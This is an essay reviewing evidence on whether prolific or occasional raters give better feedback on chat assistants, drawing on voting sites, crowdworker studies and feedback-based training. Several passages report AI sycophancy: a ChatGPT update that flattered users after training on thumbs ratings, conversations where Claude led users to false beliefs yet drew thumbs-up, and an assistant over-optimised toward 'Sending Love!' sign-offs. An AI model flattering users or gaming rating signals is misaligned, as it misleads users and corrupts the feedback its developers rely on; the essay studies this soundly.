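# Are prolific raters a better or worse signal than occasional users of chat assistants?

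## What is a prolific rater, and what would make one a good signal?

Companies that run chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, invite users to rate the answers. They use the ratings to compare versions of an assistant, and some also train new versions on them. Most users rate rarely or never, but a small number, called prolific raters here, give many ratings and probably supply a large share of the total. Occasional raters give one or a few. It matters whose ratings a company relies on, because the two groups may want different things from an assistant and may judge the same answer differently.

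### How users rate, and what happens to the ratings

The most familiar feedback tool is a pair of thumbs under each answer, sometimes with a box for comments. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several features of eBay, which took part in the research. They found buttons that users could easily miss, unclear wording, and no official standard for designing such tools. A thumb is an absolute judgment of whether an answer is good enough, made without another answer to compare it with.

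In a relative judgment, a person picks the better of two answers. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The visitor has four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, so the site's votes mix relative and absolute judgments.

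Users also give feedback in their messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted this feedback into praise, rephrased requests, complaints that an answer is wrong (with or without a correction) and requests for clarification. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave.

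Deliberate ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages and gave about 200 thumbs ratings, a rate of 0.6%. Software that looked for pleasure or annoyance in the wording of their messages found it in about 8% of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that visitors to a public website where an AI system reviews research papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. Some people do not know that they can rate. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and of the roughly eighty who explained why they gave no feedback, 27 had been unaware of the option and 21 lacked the time or interest.

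To train an assistant on human preferences, developers collect people's ratings of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The judgments traditionally come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. The team instead used ratings from Meta's own assistant, where users can put a heart on an answer and about one answer in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with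 the real change in hearts (1 is perfect), and the team recommends it as one check before a release. When they trained an assistant on the predicted hearts, users gave it up to 28% more of them, but too much of this training made it sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training included a reward based on thumbs ratings. The new model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company named the thumbs reward as one of several changes that probably combined to cause the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went with the users' judgment. The episode shows that ratings from a small minority of users can change an assistant for everybody. OpenAI's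 account doesn't break the ratings down by rater, so it isn't evidence against prolific or occasional raters in particular.

### Four meanings of "heavy"

A "heavy" or "experienced" user can mean someone who rates a lot, uses assistants a lot, has used them for a long time, or has expertise, either in the subject in question or in how assistants tend to go wrong. The term "heavy user" is best kept for people who use assistants a lot, whether or not they rate the answers.

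Suppose a hospital pharmacist named Ines has used ChatGPT two or three times a month since early 2023, mostly to plan holidays, and has never rated an answer. One Sunday she casts 140 votes on Chatbot Arena, nearly all on computer code, which she cannot read. She is a prolific rater and a long-standing user, but she is not a heavy user, and her expertise is irrelevant to what she rated. A researcher who ranks voters by number of votes will find her near the top, but one who looks for voters who return month after month will miss her. OpenAI has no ratings from her, though one thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer about blood thinners might be more useful to it than all 140 votes.

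Two of these meanings describe different groups of voters in the Chatbot Arena records. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters in their main sample cast 22% of the votes. Voters whose activity on the site spanned at least a month made up 6% of the total and cast 29% of the votes. Someone who voted only once in January and once in March would count as a returning voter but not a prolific one.

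### How much comes from how few

Those percentages are approximate because the log identifies voters by network address, so a person who votes at home and at work counts as two, and an office that shares a connection may count as one. The sample has about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. By simple division, the top 1% cast an average of about 70 votes each, and everyone else cast two or three. A prolific rater on Chatbot Arena is therefore more often someone who voted for a few evenings than someone who votes habitually.

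3D Arena, a similar site for models that turn pictures into 3D objects, seems at first to have a flatter distribution of votes. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 registered users, of whom 61.6% cast ten votes or fewer, 34.7% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert concludes that engagement is broad and does not depend on a few "super voters".

The figures do not quite establish that, because they count the people above a threshold rather than the share of votes those people cast. The 3.7% are about 300 people with at least 51 votes each, so together they cast at least 12% of all votes, and it could be several times as much. The mean of 15.2 votes, nearly double the median of 8, also points to a long tail. The typical voter does differ, casting several times as many votes on 3D Arena as on Chatbot Arena.

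Community Notes, where volunteers rate notes that add context to posts on the social network X, is more lopsided. The top 1% of raters give 23.1% of the ratings and the top 10% give 61.5%, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

No company that runs a chat assistant has published how many thumbs ratings each user gives. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, regularly reports topics, age groups, regions and work use, but not ratings, and the list of columns that OpenAI issued with an earlier version has no field for them. Meta's figure of one in a thousand is a rate per message, and Google's numbers are totals. The 200 or so ratings in the Google data fell in about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers gave them. The other 250 or more gave none in nine weeks, although Nam and colleagues had included only people with more than ten requests. The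 ratings could have come from 100 developers or from 15. The claim that a few people supply most thumbs ratings is therefore a reasonable inference from voting sites and X, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

### What counts as a good rating

A rater can be good in at least four ways. Accuracy means giving verdicts that match answers known to be right. Self-consistency means giving the same verdict when shown the same material again. Agreement means giving the same verdicts as other raters. Representativeness applies more to groups than to individuals. A group of raters is representative if its judgments, taken together, resemble those of the people whose opinion one wants to know.

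A rater or panel can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A voter who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, but accurate only to the extent that longer answers are better. If most other voters also prefer longer answers, this voter will often agree with them too. A lawyer who is the only rater to notice that an answer cites a nonexistent case is accurate but disagrees with everyone else. A panel can represent the whole population of users even if each member would change half of their verdicts when asked again a week later.

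Agreement is the easiest of the four to compute, and Ebert uses it to catch fraud on 3D Arena. A statistical test flags any account whose votes differ from the consensus by an amount that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 times, and it flagged 31 accounts. Such a strict limit is sensible for catching cheats, but agreement would be a poor way to find good judges, because voters on the site favoured bright, textured objects, while professionals need a clean mesh, the net of polygons that lets an animator bend and move the object. An animator who always voted for the better mesh would look worse the more votes she cast. Checks of this sort also work only on prolific raters, because someone with three votes can hardly depart from the consensus far enough to be flagged.

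Two kinds of error, noise and bias, underlie all four measures. Noise is random, as when a user clicks the wrong thumb button, skims the answer, or is in a bad mood. It cancels out over enough independent ratings, so a crowd of careless users can still produce a sound average. Bias is a systematic gap between a group's average judgment and what we want to know. If the people who rate are mostly programmers who like terse answers, and most users prefer a fuller explanation, another million ratings from programmers won't narrow the gap.

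Five hundred ratings from one person are not independent, because they all reflect that person's quirks. For estimating an average across all users, they are much less useful than single ratings from five hundred people, however careful the one person is. *Two Fault Lines* reports that a small core of very active raters on Community Notes, whose views may not represent the wider community, has an outsized influence on how the system maps opinion. It also reports that decisions on notes that draw ratings from less active people are more exposed to random noise.

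How much each error matters depends on the question. Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a piece of code runs or whether two medicines are safe together. For these, it matters little whether raters are representative of users, and one rater who knows the answer is more useful than many who guess. Other questions are about what users want, such as how long or warm an answer should be, or whether it should include a joke. For these, a rater whose tastes differ from most users' is a poor guide, even if their ratings are sincere and consistent.

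A thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not show which of these questions the user had in mind. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average when there were signs that the assistant had led the user to adopt a false belief. Those ratings may be honest reports of satisfaction, but they are misleading as a measure of truth.

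### The two views

The case for trusting prolific raters starts with practice. Someone who has read five hundred pairs of answers recognizes padding and recurring mistakes, while a newcomer has nothing to compare an answer with and is easily impressed by fluent writing. Prolific raters are also engaged, since they keep reading without being paid, whereas a single rating from an occasional user may record little more than relief at having finished a task. Most importantly, prolific raters leave a track record. A company can slip in questions with known answers or show the same pair twice, discover that a rater is harsh or favors bullet points, and correct for it. It can't do this for people who have rated only once, so it has to guess at their biases.

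The opposing case begins with selection, meaning who starts rating and who continues. Few people rate answers at all, and fewer still rate hundreds. Whatever moves them to do so (a professional interest, loyalty to one company, a grudge) is likely to affect what they reward. They also rate answers to their own requests, which may be nothing like other people's. In conversations collected through Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model past its safety rules. A separate worry is habituation, in which repeated exposure changes how a person judges. A phrase that a newcomer finds friendly may annoy someone who has read it many times, and Chen and colleagues found that returning voters grew harsher towards models that had not changed. The consistency that the other side admires then becomes part of the problem, because errors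 in the same direction do not cancel out.

A company can correct for selection by giving each prolific rater less weight or by recruiting the kinds of people who are missing. That would not be enough to correct for habituation, because even a representative panel would drift as its members gained experience. The company would have to keep replacing them or keep measuring the drift.

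## Do crowdworkers who label a lot label better?

The case for prolific raters depends on practice making people better judges. Paid data labelling is a better place to test this than thumbs ratings, because most thumbs ratings have no correct answer to compare them with. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" pay "workers" small sums to do small tasks, some people label thousands of nearly identical items, many of which have a right answer.

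Researchers had reasons to expect that crowdworkers who label a lot would get worse. Tired people make mistakes, and workers who earn the same for careful and careless work may learn how little effort a requester will accept and do no more, which psychologists call satisficing.

### Accuracy over thousands of tasks

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers through three large jobs on a collection of photographs. In the first, workers marked part of a photo and described it in a phrase. In the second, they wrote questions and answers about a photo, and in the third, they checked those questions and answers, fifty at a time. The most active 20% of workers did about 90% of each job. The most active 1% of workers on the description job put in an estimated 45 eight-hour days each.

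The table gives the average accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks. "Start" and "end" refer to each worker's own time on the job.

| Job | All workers | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

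Very little changed. Two of the three averages fell by about a point and the third rose by about a point. Individuals rose or fell by about three points on average.

Practice did make people faster. Checkers' time per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Writers also became a little more repetitive. Across consecutive tasks, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82% to 78% in the descriptions and from 61% to 54% in the questions. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers began using stock sentences that would fit almost any photo. Those sentences were still true, so the decline does not show up in the accuracy figures.

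Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of other workers. That is a reasonable measure for this material, because people rarely disagree about things like whether a dog is jumping for a frisbee. The researchers judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. When new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, their majority matched the original one on 99.3%.

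A more serious limit is that the figures exclude anyone who grew bored or careless and quit before the hundredth task. The requesters had also admitted only workers who had had at least 95% of their earlier work accepted. So the study shows that people who stay on a job keep up their standard, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone had to stay.

A small project in which nobody left went less smoothly. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students to label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs,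 as people do when they stop paying attention.

Fatigue may not be the main reason. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Timing was a much better predictor. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to coursework deadlines, which led the students to work at different times. It is hard to see why timing alone would matter so much. If the students sat together in the early weeks and discussed the difficult tweets, the early scores were inflated and the later ones are closer to three independent opinions. There was no answer key, so lower agreement may not mean lower accuracy.

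### Staying and leaving

Hata and colleagues suspected that workers might be steady only because they were aiming at whatever standard the requester enforced, so they varied the standard in an experiment. They had 1,134 workers judge whether short descriptions matched pictures, 58 at a time. Each set contained three hidden checks with obvious answers, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the percentage correct on the last 30 checks. The requesters rejected a set of work if the worker's rating was below a threshold and the worker had missed at least one check in that set.

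The researchers randomly assigned workers a minimum rating of 96% or 70%. They showed half the workers their rating and the minimum, and told the other half only whether their work had passed. Workers who aimed for the minimum should have gradually done worse after learning that 70% was enough.

Workers did not do this. Those who could see the 70% bar averaged 93.6%, and those who could not averaged 93.3%. With the 96% bar, the averages were 95.2% when it was visible and 94.2% when it was hidden. Chance could easily have produced differences of this size.

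The bar did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% bar, 200 stopped working after they fell below it. When the visible bar was 70%, almost everyone who fell below it kept working, and many recovered.

The sorting was cruder than it looks from these numbers. Two wrong answers in the last thirty put a worker under the 96% bar. By simple probability, someone who gets 95% of checks right in the long run would be under it about 45% of the time, and someone who gets 98% right about 12% of the time, so some good workers would also have been rejected through bad luck. Most workers also abandon any job early. Fewer than a tenth reached the fiftieth task, so some of the 200 would have left anyway. Workers completed only slightly fewer tasks on average with the high bar than with the low one, about ten compared with ten and a half.

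Prolific workers can be more accurate than others even if practice hasn't helped them, because weaker workers may quit sooner. Suppose 100 people start a job. Half always get 98% of items right, and half always get 90%. The weaker half have work rejected and quit after ten tasks, while the stronger half do 500 each. A requester who compares workers by volume will find an eight-point gap and may well credit it to experience, although nobody has improved.

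The requester in this example is still right to prefer the prolific workers, but persuading the others to do 500 tasks would not make them better. On a job where nothing drives weak workers out, the number of tasks a person has done would not predict their quality.

If quality is a stable trait, a requester should be able to spot it early. Hata and colleagues tested this on the question-writing job, using workers who completed at least 200 tasks. A worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming everyone would perform at the overall average gave an error of 6.9 points. A model that allowed for a short initial learning period cut the error to 1.4 points, but needed 200 tasks. It is unknown whether the first five tasks are as informative about workers who leave early. This kind of stability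 also makes it possible to estimate a rater's reliability statistically, or to train a model on the habits of individual annotators.

The long-term workers who answered a survey were also older and more often female than the workforce on these jobs as a whole. Of the roughly 300 respondents, 73% were women and 27% were 50 or older, though women may have been more willing to answer the survey. Such a skew could bias the results when workers judge matters of taste rather than the contents of a photo.

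### Task counts and badges

Many requesters admit only workers with a minimum number of approved tasks. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) estimated that reaching 5,000 approved tasks, a common requirement, takes more than two months of badly paid work, and examined whether the requirement is worth it.

Kummerfeld sorted workers into 15 groups by their number of approved tasks and their approval rating, then gave them two language tasks with known answers. In the harder task, workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a document. Among those with approval ratings of 99% or more, groups with more approved tasks did better. In the easier task, workers scored how positive or negative ten short texts were. The most experienced group again did best, but the least experienced beat those in the middle. Approval rating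 predicted performance more reliably than experience did, since workers below 99% did poorly on both tasks.

Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so one person could move a group's result by about seven points, and the dip in the middle may be due to chance. Workers self-selected here too. For every worker who completed the harder task, three opened it and returned it unfinished, most often in the groups that scored best. Experienced workers may have done well partly because those who would have struggled declined the task. Knowing which tasks to decline is a skill, but a different one from the labeling the requester is paying for.

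Amazon also awards a "Master's" qualification to a small group of workers, partly for the quality of their work. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, report that workers with the qualification label faster and more consistently than those without it. The researchers asked both groups to grade the grammar of 960 short political arguments from 1 to 5. Master's workers took 378 seconds per task on average, and the others took 1,336. Both averages are so long for a short text that they probably include time workers spent on other things.

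The result is weaker evidence for experience than it sounds. "Consistent" refers to working times, which clustered more tightly among Master's workers. There was no answer key, so the comparison cannot show who graded better. Everyone in both groups had completed at least 5,000 tasks, so it did not include beginners either. The Master's workers did an average of 620 tasks each, so about eight people could have supplied all 4,800 of the group's grades. Ng and colleagues also found that a Master's worker's speed was related to agreement with the average grade, but they report the direction inconsistently. In the text, they write that faster workers strayed further from the average, but in the caption to their graph, they write that slower workers did.

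By contrast, in another of their datasets, made up of messages from players of the board game Diplomacy, agreement between annotators was lower where they had completed more tasks (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Ng and colleagues treat high output as a possible sign of fatigue, but the correlation could also arise if workers who were hasty from the start got through more tasks.

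The time a worker takes may be a poor guide to quality. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers who spent longer on a survey of 20 texts agreed no better with three human coders than quicker workers did. The paper's explanation is that quality depends more on the text and the labelling rule than on the person applying it.

Chat assistants have since made speed and regularity harder to interpret. Ng and colleagues list bots and scripts among the persistent problems of paid labelling. A worker who pasted every item into ChatGPT would be fast and tireless and might look very consistent, but the requester would be paying for ChatGPT's labels. This can't explain the steadiness that Hata and colleagues found, because they collected their data years before such assistants were available.

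### Having seen the question before

Psychologists who recruit through Mechanical Turk have another worry about experience, which is that many participants have already seen the same questions. They call this non-naivety. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, found that the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42% of the tasks in their records. They also ran two studies comparing standard workers, who had an approval rating of at least 95% and more than 100 completed tasks, with new workers, who had completed fewer than 50.

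The new workers did fairly well. In the first study, 79% of them passed all four attention checks, compared with 81% of standard workers. In the second, the figures were 79% and 91%. New workers contradicted themselves, such as by claiming to be both organized and disorganized, slightly less than standard workers in the first study and about as often in the second. They took about 18 minutes to complete a survey that standard workers finished in about 12.

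The standard workers' experience showed most clearly on three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Psychologists use these to measure how far people reflect before answering. Standard workers solved about two of the three in both studies, while new workers averaged 1.3 in the first study and 0.8 in the second. At least three-quarters of the standard workers had seen the puzzles before, compared with about a quarter of the new ones. Many standard workers may have remembered the answers, so their higher scores don't show that they are more thoughtful.

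In the first study, new workers were also more likely than standard workers to be Christian (54% vs. 38%) and less likely to be Democrats (31% vs. 48%).

Robinson and colleagues have commercial ties to the subject. Their affiliations include the company Prime Research Solutions, and their records came from TurkPrime, which helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk and has an interest in showing that fresh participants are plentiful. But their results on data quality, particularly in the second study, are mixed enough that they don't read as promotional.

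Repeated exposure also changes experimental results. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days to a month apart. The average effect of the experimental manipulations fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, according to *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science.

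The drop was largest among people who saw a different version of the task the second time. In one well-known experiment of this general kind, people choose between two responses to an epidemic, described either by how many people they will save or by how many will die. The options are the same in both versions, but people tend to choose differently. Someone who has seen both versions may notice that the options are the same. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence that this explained the drop, and exposure can matter even when people do not remember the earlier study. But basic findings about perception and memory, where participants can't easily guess the experimenter's aim, seem to hold up when people repeat the task.

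Taking many surveys does not seem to make people's answers less consistent. *Survey Professionalism*, which used records of people's web browsing, found that professional survey-takers' answers were about as stable from one survey to the next as other people's. But many of the professionals tried to take the same survey more than once, and a requester who screened only for self-consistency would have no reason to reject them.

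A chatbot user who has given twenty models the same logic puzzle will be hard to fool, but can no longer report how a clear explanation of the puzzle seems to someone who needs one.

### Without pay, rejection or an answer key

The best explanation for why prolific workers on Mechanical Turk might label better than others is that careless workers drop out. They risk losing income and a good approval rating, and many leave a job when their work begins to fail. This process is largely missing from chat assistants. Nobody rejects a chatbot user's careless ratings or tells the user about them, so the user can go on rating carelessly for years. Users do stop rating, but probably because they are bored or busy, which has no obvious connection with how well they judge.

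Unpaid rating has some advantages. Users who gain nothing from a hundredth rating have little reason to rush it, and they can stop when they are tired. They should be less tempted to give the kind of stock answers that a few of the image describers fell back on.

Without an answer key, a company will find it hard to identify its good raters. Hata and colleagues could score people on five tasks because other workers had judged the same items. A chatbot user normally rates an answer that no other user sees, so the company has no majority vote to compare the rating with. It could plant answers with known faults, but only on questions that have a right answer.

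The evidence that crowdworkers stay steady also comes from tasks whose standard did not change. A correct description of a photo in the first month is still correct in the ninth. A thumbs-up means "good enough", which depends on what the user has come to expect, and stable accuracy on Mechanical Turk doesn't show that users' expectations are stable too.

Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers had a very brief learning period and then levelled off, which is the finding most likely to carry over to chat assistants. If rating chat answers is similar, people who rate once never get past that period, while those who have rated ten answers have learned most of what practice can teach them. Someone with a thousand ratings would then be faster than someone with ten, but hardly more accurate.

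## Does frequent use of chat assistants make people better judges of their answers?

Practice may help more with judging chat answers than it did with labelling photos, since the answers are longer and their faults are harder to see. People can also learn about these faults by using an assistant every day. If use alone made people better judges, a company could choose raters by how much they use the assistant instead of waiting for them to build up a record of ratings.

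### Spotting machine-written text

The most impressive results for frequent users come from a related task, telling machine-written articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles in English. Half came from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Chat models wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of a real article. The readers, who were not told whether they were right, decided whether a person or a machine had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

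Nine people read the first 60 articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing, and most of those four had hardly used them at all. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. The other five often used language models for writing, and on average they flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and only 3% of the human ones.

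Only these five went on to the remaining 240 articles, which the researchers made progressively harder to classify. Some came from a different company's model, and some had been paraphrased. For the last batch, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, then told the model to avoid those clues. The readers' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch, and it misclassified only one of the 300 overall. Of the automatic detectors the researchers tested, only one commercial product did as well.

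Individual readers were less dependable than the majority. One reader caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles but only 5 of the 30 written by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to avoid detection. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

Non-users and frequent users looked for different signs of machine writing. Non-users treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign, whereas frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-users expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but frequent users knew the opposite was true. Non-users also attributed neutral-sounding articles to machines, so they flagged many human-written ones. Frequent users mentioned vocabulary in about half of their explanations and sentence structure in about a third. They also noticed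 lists of exactly three things, cheerful conclusions and quoted experts who all spoke the same way. One noticed that the models kept reusing certain names. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

### How the researchers found the five

Russell and colleagues chose readers largely for their earlier performance. They began with five people. One of them, an editor who worked on machine-written text every day, did almost perfectly, so they looked for others like this editor and found ten frequent users with a background in writing or editing. These ten were tested on five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch. Four of those five classified at least 90% of the batch correctly and joined the study.

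The 93% on the first batch is therefore partly a result of the entry requirement. The later batches are a fairer test because they played no part in the selection. Averaging the individual scores for those batches gives a detection rate of about 86%, with about 6% of human articles wrongly flagged. That is still very good, but the non-users stopped after the first 60 articles, so there is no comparison group.

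It is also unclear how common the skill is among frequent users. Four of the ten recruits reached the standard, but the five who failed the trial might have done well on easier articles. Someone guessing at random would pass such a trial about 19% of the time, so about two of ten guessers would pass. The method suits the researchers' aim of finding the upper limit of human performance, but the result doesn't show how accurate a typical heavy user is.

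How often people use language models may not be what matters most. One of the four poor readers used them daily, for work in finance and operations, while three of the five good readers used them only weekly. A career in writing was not enough either, since the poor readers included a writer and a copywriter who had little or no experience with these models. The most likely explanation is that it helps to work closely with machine-written prose, as an editor does, though the sample is small.

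*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) fits this explanation. The researchers expected frequent users of language models to be better at recognising the models' writing, but frequency of use did not predict success. They asked about use in general, which would include people who ask an assistant for recipes or code and never look closely at its style.

### From style to truth

A person rating a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and has to decide whether it is true or useful. Most of the clues that identified the articles as machine-written have no bearing on truth. An answer that calls sleep "crucial" and "a testament to self-care" may contain sound medical advice, and a plainly written answer may recommend a dangerous dose. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and their readers seldom used it as a clue.

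The two skills overlap more when an answer's usefulness depends on how well it is written. The readers complained of over-explanation and irrelevant detail, which are faults in an answer, so they would probably be good judges of a cover letter or a speech. But a reader who has learned to dislike certain words might mark down a correct explanation because it contains them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people answers with known errors and compared how many heavy and light users found. Studies mostly record what people believe about mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed about 1,500 people and found that 70% thought these tools made mistakes at least sometimes. Users were no more likely than non-users to think mistakes were frequent, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. This is a little surprising, since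 users have had more chances to notice mistakes. It does not show that the two groups are equally good at finding a particular mistake, because a person can know that errors are common and still miss one.

When users describe how they catch errors, they talk about knowing the subject. An interviewee in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) noticed ChatGPT's mistakes on topics they had already been researching, while another relied on a feeling that the wording was odd. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), a user who had built ChatGPT into their daily work felt able to correct it on business software, which they knew well. People who asked about unfamiliar fields, such as aerospace engineering, were less sure whether the answers were right. These are people's impressions of their own ability, which nobody tested. Still, frequent use for one subject, such as travel, seems unlikely to teach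 someone to spot mistakes in an unrelated one, such as tax.

Ordinary users find real faults. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and asked models to revise the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. Another model judged whether each revision had worked, but its verdicts on these conversations matched a human check only weakly, so the exact figures are doubtful. The study did not separate experienced users from beginners, so the complaints could have come mostly from either group.

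### Better results and misplaced confidence

Experienced users seem to get more out of an assistant. In its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose and the country.

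Anthropic names two possible reasons besides practice. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up before the six months were over. Dropout of this kind can also make prolific crowdworkers look better than the rest. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a conversation in which the user accepted a wrong answer and thanked the assistant could easily have counted as a success.

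Even if the whole gap came from practice, it would show that people learn to ask better questions, which is a different skill from judging the replies. Practice could also make their ratings less representative. A user who has learned to give clear instructions gets the assistant's best replies, so a thumbs-up from that user is weak evidence of how well the assistant handles a beginner's vague request.

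Some evidence suggests that heavy use makes people overrate their judgment. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links "heavy or unreflective" use of AI to poorer self-monitoring and to confidence that doesn't match accuracy. The proposed explanation is that difficulty normally prompts people to check their work, and a fluent, instant answer removes the feeling of difficulty. The declines in the studies covered by the review were small to moderate.

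This evidence is hard to apply to raters. The review set out to collect harms, so it would not give a balanced picture of frequent use. It also groups heavy use with unreflective use, although heavy users can be reflective, such as editors who correct machine-written drafts all day. Finally, it reports that novices are especially prone to accept answers without checking them, which is a reason to worry about beginners as well as frequent users.

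In the experiment with articles, the non-users overrated themselves. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, though their accuracy was close to chance. The frequent users averaged 4.4 on the same articles but were far more accurate, and they became less confident as the articles got harder. But they had been chosen for their accuracy, so their good sense of their own limits may not be typical of heavy users either.

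### Chatbot Arena votes against expert judgments

Voting sites offer a more direct test, because an expert can judge the same pair of answers as the original voter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test from the site's first year, using 160 votes drawn at random from contests between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and two weaker ones. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

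Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) made a similar check in *VisionArena* for questions about images, with doctoral students as the experts. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed. Chiang and colleagues compared the voters with each of two experts separately, so those rows have two figures.

| Contest | Voters with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
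| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| VisionArena, with ties | 56% | 59% |

The voters did fairly well. In the second contest, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Much of the disagreement between experts arose because the question had no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, compared with 89% and 87% for the experts, as one would expect if some voters were in a hurry.

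All the models in these checks are now obsolete, and hurried voters may find current models' errors harder to notice. More importantly for comparing raters, neither check separated voters by how often they voted. The first was probably too small to do so usefully. If the most active 1% of voters cast about a fifth of the votes, as in the larger sample that Chen and colleagues studied, they cast about 35 of the 160. Only a gap of about 16 percentage points or more between them and the other voters would then have been distinguishable from chance.

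No later study seems to have compared how well frequent and occasional users judge answers. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, tested its expert voters for agreement and self-consistency and assessed votes from the wider research community, but these checks do not compare frequent with occasional voters. Chen and colleagues come closest, finding that people with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers slightly more often than others voting in the same month. They also found that voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, but they calculated this only for all voters together.

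A researcher could use the same log to calculate this figure separately for people who cast one vote and people who cast a hundred. This would still be a weaker test than an expert check, because the votes themselves determine which model counts as stronger. A group that shared the majority's mistakes would therefore score well.

### Careless votes

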